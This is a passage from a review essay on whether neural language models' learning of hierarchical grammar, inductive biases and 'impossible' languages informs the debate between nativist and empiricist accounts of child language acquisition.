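Nearly all the networks could detect the grammatical features when nothing else distinguished the groups. But when a superficial feature would also work, those trained on up to a billion words mostly used that instead. Only the standard RoBERTa often used the grammatical feature, and much of the time it did not. Networks trained on more text needed fewer clear examples to switch to the grammatical feature. In one task, 10 clear examples among 10,000 were enough for the standard RoBERTa, while the networks trained on 100 million or a billion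 words needed 100.

This is evidence that a preference can come from the training text, since the standard RoBERTa did not have it before training. But 30 billion words is about 300 times the upper estimate of what a child hears by puberty, so the result does not explain how children acquire their preference. The result also concerns grammar broadly, because some of the features, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, do not involve nested phrases.

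### Training for longer

Two earlier studies had reported that transformers, like most of the recurrent networks, chose linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, suspected that the earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers to predict the next word on the same question and tense tasks for 300,000 steps, long after accuracy on familiar sentence types had stopped improving. They used networks with 2 to 10 layers and 10 random starts for each depth.

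By the time earlier researchers would have stopped training, the best networks followed the hierarchical rule on fewer than 40% of the withheld questions and fewer than half of the tense sentences. By the end, the averages had risen to roughly 80%, and some copies were almost perfect. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training examples. Most networks of medium depth learned the rule, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed.

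So a network does not need a tree-shaped design to learn a hierarchical rule. But learning was slow and depended on repetition. In a later study with the same number of steps, the network went through its 100,000 examples 24 times. A child does not hear the same sentences over and over, and Murty and colleagues did not test whether the shift would occur with less text.

### Predicting every word

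Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found another difference between the studies. McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks only to turn a given statement into the correct question, so errors in predicting the statement did not count. A network trained on next-word prediction has to predict every word of both.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training goals on five tasks, including questions in English and German, the passive and verb agreement, training five copies from different random starts in each case. Only next-word prediction consistently led to the hierarchical rule, averaging about 75% on English questions and on tense, with some copies scoring 100%. All but one of the other goals did worse on questions at every network size. The exception, which resembles next-word prediction but scores only the answer, succeeded in three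 of five copies when the network had 12 layers. A GRU also learned the hierarchical question rule when trained to predict every word, but not when trained to produce only the answer. The training goal may therefore partly explain the failures of 2020.

They then switched off some of the networks' attention operations without changing the parameters. One partly trained network followed the hierarchical question rule 30% of the time. It followed that rule every time with one set of operations switched off, and never with a different set off. The network contained working versions of both rules. The linear version appeared at about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one at about 9,000, so these networks did not prefer hierarchy from the start. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear version.

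To explain why networks tend to learn the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues used a method from Perfors and colleagues that scores a grammar by its simplicity and its fit to the data. They compared four grammars for sentences with verb agreement. The scores are logarithms, so a grammar's total is the sum of its simplicity and fit scores, and the best total is the one closest to zero.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
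|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −203 |
| Linear rule | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of all sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | **−172** |

For a training set with 120 types of sentence, a linear grammar fits slightly better than a grammar with nested phrases but needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the nested grammar is the better overall description. For a set with only 12 types, a grammar without any structure is best. Transformers trained on the varied set made the verb agree with its subject nearly every time, while those trained on the small set showed no preference between the two rules. This fits the idea that next-word prediction favours whichever grammar describes whole sentences most compactly, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two sets of sentences and one task.

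### Which sentences the network reads

In all these experiments on questions, the copying task included statements with a clause inside the subject, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested the effect of these statements. They kept the ambiguous training questions the same and varied only the statements, with 50 random starts for each version. When no statement had a clause inside its subject, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical question rule. When every statement had one, most networks learned it. The statements are only indirect evidence about how to form questions, but to predict "does" in the example above, a network has to connect it to a subject several words back.

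Variety mattered as well as type:

- *Fewer than about 5 sentence structures:* the networks memorised the structures they had seen and could not extend the rule to others.
- *Between 5 and 20:* many networks swung back and forth between rules during training.
- *50 or more:* the networks settled reliably on the hierarchical rule.

This supports the empiricist claim that a learner can infer the question rule from other sentences. It also suggests why Yedetore and colleagues' networks failed to learn it from real speech to children. When only 1% of the statements had a clause inside the subject, Qin and colleagues' networks reliably learned the linear rule. Such statements are probably also rare in speech to children, because the sentences are so short.

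Speech to children may still have some advantage over other text. According to *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that it biases networks towards hierarchical rules better than standard training text does.

### Putting a preference in on purpose

Another approach is to give a network a known bias before it reads any English. Hu, Petty and colleagues first trained transformers on strings from simple artificial languages and then on ordinary web text. Yang and colleagues tried a similar preparation at child scale, with mixed results. Hu and colleagues worked with far more text and compared four languages:

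| Artificial language | Example |
|---|---|
| One type of bracket, correctly nested | ((())) |
| Many types of bracket, correctly nested | ([{}]) |
| Many types of bracket, which may cross | ([{])} |
| Copying | 123123 |

Crossing brackets helped most. A transformer with a billion parameters that was trained on them first needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, including the brackets, to predict text as well as one trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone. It used 33% fewer tokens and also did better on BLiMP. Random strings made the networks worse, so not just any extra practice helped. Strings with the same short sequences as the bracket strings, but which did not follow the bracket rule, helped less than real ones. Beyond a certain amount, practice made the networks worse at predicting English.

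Hu and colleagues conclude that the best preparation contains nested structure and is easy for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. Their evidence for nesting is mixed. The copying language, which has no nesting, made the networks worse at predicting text but raised their scores on BLiMP. The saving in tokens is also modest compared with the gap between networks and children, since 1.10 billion tokens is still several times what a child hears by puberty.

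McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025, tried to install a more precise bias, a preference for languages with short descriptions. Their method has three steps:

1. **Define the preference.** A probabilistic model builds artificial languages out of simple operations, such as "one or more copies of". Languages that need few operations are more probable. An example is an A followed by one or more C's and then by F or B.
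2. **Draw languages from it.** Each one supplies some strings for training and others for testing.
3. **Adjust the starting point.** A copy of an LSTM trains on one language and takes the test. The researchers then change the original network's starting parameters so that its next copy would learn that language better. They repeat this with thousands of languages.

On 56 new artificial languages, the prepared LSTM needed about as many examples as the best earlier Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many. The prepared LSTM also learned from 8.5 million words of speech to children, a task too large for the Bayesian learner, and it did better than an ordinary LSTM on recursion, the nesting of a structure inside another of its kind.

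Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the network acquired the preference. They argue that the method only gives it a good starting point, because nothing in its later training rewards simple solutions. The original study stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Tarshish and colleagues continued the training, the network began to memorise its examples and did worse on new strings. They also object that the original score counted only the 25 most common strings in each language. In a language where every string has some number of A's followed by the same number of B's, a network trained on 1,000 strings got a perfect score but could not tell where a string should end once there were more than 38 A's. The Bayesian learner had found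 the rule for any length.

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer another explanation of the benefit. They found that preparing a network on one well-chosen language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, apparently because the one language taught it a useful mechanism such as counting. If so, the method is better evidence that a suitable starting point speeds up learning than that a network can inherit a particular preference. That may be enough for the debate about children, since a genome would only have to supply a starting point, and neither the counting mechanism nor the preference for short descriptions is specific to language.

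### Whether such a preference is innate grammar

Nativists can read these results as support. Every network that learned a hierarchical rule had some advantage, such as supplied trees, a long training run, or a set of sentences rich in the right structures. Nearly all children learn the question rule from ordinary speech, and they seldom front the wrong auxiliary, whereas networks with the same design and training get different results depending on their random start. On this reading, children must have a stronger bias than any of these networks, and that bias would be innate even if it were general.

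These experiments trace the bias towards hierarchical rules to the goal of predicting every item in a sequence, a tendency towards compact descriptions, and variety in the data. None of these is specific to language, so empiricists can accept an innate bias and still deny that it is grammar. Murty and colleagues saw the same late shift in transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, which are not a human language. The networks could also learn linear rules when the data required them, whereas Chomsky suggested in 1980 that the mind's notation for grammar cannot express "leftmost".

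The empiricists have the better argument about the definition, because a preference for compact descriptions would apply to family trees or computer code as much as to English. But the nativists are in a stronger position on the evidence about children, because the experiments that produced a hierarchical preference used artificial sentences or far more text than a child hears. This gap in the evidence does not show that the missing bias is specific to language. A hidden bias towards hierarchy in the networks' design is also not a good explanation of GPT-3's success, because in these experiments such a bias was weak or absent at the start, and a preference appeared only after training on suitable data.

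How much remains in dispute depends on what nativists include in universal grammar. If it includes only Merge, Chomsky's joining operation, it is close to a capacity for nested phrases, and the two sides would disagree mainly about whether that capacity evolved for language. If it also includes limits on movement, a preference for hierarchy cannot replace it. That preference could lead a learner to the right question rule, but the learner would still need some other way to find out that English blocks movement out of a clause beginning with "whether" and Norwegian allows it.

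## Do networks learn languages that humans could not?

The networks in the previous experiments could learn linear rules when the data called for them. Some nativists see this flexibility as a reason to disregard language models. No known language makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, although people could communicate in such a language. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argue in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (2023) that the discovery of such impossible languages is a major result of modern linguistics. On this view, children could not acquire these languages in the ordinary way, and adults can work out some of the rules but treat them as puzzles rather than as language.

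Chomsky objects that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which he compares such models to a theory of physics that consists of two words, "Anything goes". The theory would allow every law of nature, but also everything impossible.

### The evidence from people

The best-known evidence comes from a brain-imaging experiment published in 2003 by Mariacristina Musso, Moro and colleagues. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same vocabulary but depended on counting words, for example to place a negative. As the participants learned, activity in Broca's area, a region associated with language, increased for the real rules but not for the invented ones.

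Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe an earlier study in which Neil Smith and colleagues taught Christopher, a savant with a gift for languages, both Berber and Epun, an invented language with supposedly impossible rules. He learned Berber easily but had trouble with some of Epun's rules, including one that depended on counting words.

These studies suggest that people process counting rules differently. They do not show that a child could not learn such rules, since all the learners were adults who already had a language. Nobody can raise a child on an impossible language to test this, so the claim that such languages are unlearnable rests mainly on their absence from the world, which could have other causes, such as pressure to communicate efficiently.

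### Altered versions of English

For years, the claim that networks learn impossible languages rested on a single experiment. In *Priorless recurrent networks learn curiously* (2020), Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural versions of English, including one with partly reversed sentences and one with a scrambled vocabulary. The networks still became highly accurate on subject-verb agreement. They could therefore learn something from unnatural text, but the experiment did not show that they learned it as easily as English.

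Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, measured how easily a network learns each kind of text. They made more than a dozen versions of the BabyLM collection of about 100 million words, rewriting its sentences by a fixed recipe for each version. They then trained a small GPT-2 on each version from five random starts. The table shows the main recipes applied to "He cleans his very messy shelves".

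| Version | Recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy his shelves He very cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One reordering for all sentences of the same length | very He shelves cleans messy his |
| Local shuffle | One reordering within each group of 3, 5 or 10 words | his He cleans shelves very messy |
| Even-odd | Every second word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very shelves |
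| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed marker, R, runs backwards | He cleans R shelves messy very his |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence runs backwards, including the marker | shelves messy very his R cleans He |
| Counting | The verb loses its ending, and a marker (S for singular, P for plural) appears four words later | He clean his very messy shelves S |

The control for the shuffles was ordinary English, and the control for the reversals was English with the marker R added. For the counting rule, the control was English with S or P directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy shelves". Shuffling and reversing moved tokens instead of whole words, so they could break up a word. For example, GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens. A second version of the counting rule put the marker four tokens after the verb.

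Kallini and colleagues compared the versions by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A model that has learned its language better has a lower perplexity on new sentences.

The random shuffle was hardest for GPT-2 to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. Local shuffles were easier, especially in small groups. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle in groups of three came closest to English in difficulty, but English was easier than every shuffle throughout training. The reversals were much closer in difficulty to their control. For the counting rules, the control had only slightly lower perplexity than the other versions.

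They therefore tested the counting rules more closely. After "He clean" in the control language, a model that has learned the rule should assign a high probability to S and a low one to "his". GPT-2 learned to predict the marker in the right place in all three languages, but more confidently in the control. It also learned to count tokens better than words, presumably because it processes text as tokens.

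In a third experiment, they copied parts of GPT-2's internal state from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, to find which parts made it switch from S to P. In all three languages, the early layers stored the subject's number at the subject's position. After about the third layer, this information moved to the position just before the marker. GPT-2 arrived at this solution sooner in the control language.

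The experiments refute the absolute claim that models learn impossible languages as well as possible ones. But the largest differences are the least informative. A random shuffle removes any information that word order carried, so even a perfect learner would predict the text badly. The counting rules, which matter more to linguists, reduced GPT-2's performance only slightly, and it handled them with the same internal mechanisms as the natural rule.

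*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) adds a mathematical objection. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, a learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another, so any learner will find some languages harder than English. The paper argues that the relevant evidence is therefore the impossible languages that networks learn easily, which count against networks as models of people. Like Chomsky's objection, this counts against Piantadosi's strong claim much more than against the limited one.

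### What the counting test left out

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), Hunter finds a flaw in the comparison between the counting rule and its control. Linguists claim that when two related items are apart, human grammars locate them by phrases and never by counting. The comparison doesn't test this claim, because the control language always puts the marker next to its verb. GPT-2 may have had more trouble with the counting rule because it had to place the marker at a distance.

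A fair test needs a second language in which the marker is also at a distance, but in a place that depends on phrases. Hunter suggests putting it after the verb's object:

| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

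If GPT-2 learned the phrase rule more easily, it would share the human asymmetry. Hunter does not predict the result. He points out that linguists would disagree about where the object ends in some sentences, and that a program would have difficulty finding that point automatically. His objection applies only to the counting rules, not to the shuffling results.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object to Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages from more to less impossible. They argue that a structure either occurs in some human language or does not, and that no theory justifies the ranking. They concede that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible, and that Piantadosi was right to complain that nobody had justified the idea empirically. This is also a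 problem for nativists, because their argument depends on knowing which languages people cannot learn.

### Do the results hold beyond English?

Two teams repeated the experiment in other languages and reached different conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues used translations of the same sentences, so that differences in content could not affect the results. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) used Wikipedia text and altered it in more ways, including swapping the first and third words of every sentence.

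| | Yang, Aoyama and colleagues | Ziv, Lan and Chemla |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12 | 9 |
| Text per language | About 10 million words | 90 million tokens |
| Alterations | Shuffles and full reversal | Shuffles, reversals, the swap and a counting rule |
| Tokens | Pieces of words | Whole words |
| Was the real language easier? | Yes, than every altered version in 11 languages | In 28 of 54 comparisons |

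Ziv, Lan and Chemla's 28 out of 54 is about what chance would produce. The real language was easier than the version with neighbouring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages, but easier than the fully reversed version in only two. In Italian, the exception, the swapped version had a slightly lower perplexity than the real language, but the difference was not significant.

The teams contradict each other on full reversal. Ziv, Lan and Chemla acknowledge that differences in training may be responsible. They left out the usual warm-up, in which the size of each adjustment to the network rises gradually at the start. Their choice of tokens may also matter. Reversing pieces of words scrambles the spelling as well as the sentence, so broken words may explain part of the difficulty in the earlier experiments. Reversing whole words keeps phrases together and leaves each word with the same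 neighbours.

There is also some doubt about whether full reversal belongs in the test. Ziv, Lan and Chemla count it as impossible because it disrupts the link between a word like "himself" and the name it refers to. But the same three researchers, with Katzir, write in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) that linguists do not consider it humanly impossible. Without full reversal, the count would be 26 out of 45, still not much better than chance.

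The score of 28 also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and most of the learning curves nearly coincided. It is good evidence that GPT-2 has no consistent preference across these alterations, but not that every alteration is as easy to learn as the real language. Ziv, Lan and Chemla reasonably argue that if the preference depends on details of training, it cannot explain why human languages are as they are.

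Both teams agree that perplexity does not separate human languages as a group from impossible ones. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by perplexity, and it scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Text is more predictable in some languages than in others for many reasons, so it may be unreasonable to expect perplexity to separate the two groups.

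### Languages that are possible but unlikely

Many conceivable languages break a strong tendency among human languages without breaking any supposed law. Languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, nearly always have prepositions ("in the house"), while languages that put the verb at the end, such as Japanese, tend to put the equivalent word after the noun. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such tendencies one at a time, producing English phrases like "the house in" and making the opposite changes to Japanese. They trained GPT-2 and a model similar to BERT on 100 million words of each version.

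By the end of training, perplexity was about the same for the altered and real languages in nine of the ten cases. Real English was easier over the whole course of training, but real Japanese was not. The difference was clearer in a more specific test, which used pairs of sentences that differed only in the relevant word order. The models trained on real languages chose their own order more reliably in all ten cases, though the models trained on altered languages still did far better than chance.

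A program made the changes, sometimes incorrectly. When linguists checked a sample, between 55% and 96% of the program's swaps were right, depending on the rule and the language, although most of the resulting sentences still seemed valid. Errors make a text less regular and harder to learn, so some of the models' difficulty may come from the errors rather than the word order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors could even explain the whole effect.

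Yang, Aoyama and colleagues tested the order of words inside noun phrases, where some arrangements do not occur in any known language. One of their versions contained sentences like "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". In all four languages they tested, GPT-2's perplexity was lower for such versions than for the real language. They suggest that imposing one strict order everywhere made the text more predictable by removing exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

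When tested on pairs of sentences, models trained on the two arrangements that no language uses preferred the order they were trained on less reliably than models trained on the real languages did. Some of this gap may come from altering a language at all, rather than from a human-like preference, because in English and Chinese the models also did worse on altered versions with orders that occur in other languages.

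### Word orders the model had never seen

A network may also favour a human-like order without having seen an example of it. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs", and "these two dogs", not "two these dogs". The adjective is closest to the noun, then the number, then a word like "these". Some languages, such as English, put these words before the noun and others put them after it, but 472 of 576 sampled languages (82%) kept this order of closeness.

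People seem to prefer placing adjectives closer to the noun than other modifiers, such as numerals. In a 2014 experiment, Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught participants an invented language using phrases with only one modifier each. When participants then had to combine two modifiers, they mostly kept the adjective closest to the noun.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a similar problem. In 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia, they rewrote every noun phrase with more than one modifier, so that "two fluffy dogs" became "two dogs" in one sentence and "fluffy dogs" in another. They trained transformers of three sizes on this text, five times each, and tested them on 150 pairs such as "two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs".

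| Model size | Chose the human-like order |
|---|---|
| 52 million parameters | 76.0% |
| 110 million | 73.3% |
| 350 million | 70.0% |

All three scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing. The models had not simply learned which words belong together, since a strategy of putting the word most closely tied to the noun next to it predicted their choices only 52% to 54% of the time. A learner could use that strategy because adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numbers are, and "this" and "these" are hardly tied to particular nouns at all.

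The text still contained indirect evidence. The researchers did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" remained, and a model could have generalized from them that "these" also comes before a number. This may help explain why the two smaller models chose "these two dogs" 94% of the time. It cannot be the whole explanation, because "the fluffy dogs" should have helped just as much with "these fluffy dogs", where the models' preference was weakest. People show the reverse pattern, with their strongest preference in phrases like "these fluffy dogs".

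### Human-like or neutral

These experiments bear on a tension that Dupre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that empiricists need networks to be both human-like and free of any built-in bias towards human grammar. If GPT-2 learned impossible languages as easily as English, nativists could not attribute its success with English to such a bias, but they could say that it learns nothing like a child. If it struggled with them, nativists could say that its designers had unknowingly built in a bias like the one children are born with.

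The networks' preference for humanlike languages could come from a general constraint on learning, and Kallini and colleagues propose one. Models that predict each token from the preceding ones learn most easily when words that predict each other are close together. This closeness would help with any kind of sequence. Kallini and colleagues' main results were the same when they removed the signals that mark each word's position.

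If this explanation is right, a network should find alterations harder to learn when they move related words apart than when they keep them together, whether or not linguists consider the result impossible. The perplexity results roughly fit this prediction. Shuffling words raised perplexity more over longer stretches, a rule that required counting four words ahead raised it only a little, and rearranging short noun phrases did not raise it. A bias specific to language should match linguists' distinction between possible and impossible rules, and GPT-2's preference mostly does not.

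Xu and colleagues note that transformers also work well on images and protein sequences, and offer this as another reason to think the bias is general. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that the design is versatile but not that its preference between word orders comes from something transformers also use on images.

A general preference for keeping related words close distinguishes English from scrambled English, which nobody thought a child could learn. It does not explain why no language has grammar rules that depend on counting words, or why islands recur across unrelated languages. An empiricist can attribute those patterns to something other than learning, such as the way people use language, but then the networks do not explain them. On balance, this reply holds up in the debate about learning, but it somewhat weakens the claim that networks resemble people.

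The results on noun phrases avoid the problem in another way. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's models acquired their preference from English text, so it need not have been there at the start. The researchers conclude that the preference can emerge without strong innate constraints. However, Alexander Martin and colleagues found in 2024 that people show the same preference in invented languages even when their native language orders these words differently, so they cannot have taken it from their native word order. A closer comparison would be to train a network on a language like theirs and then teach it an invented one. If the network did not show the preference, the source of the human preference would still need explaining.
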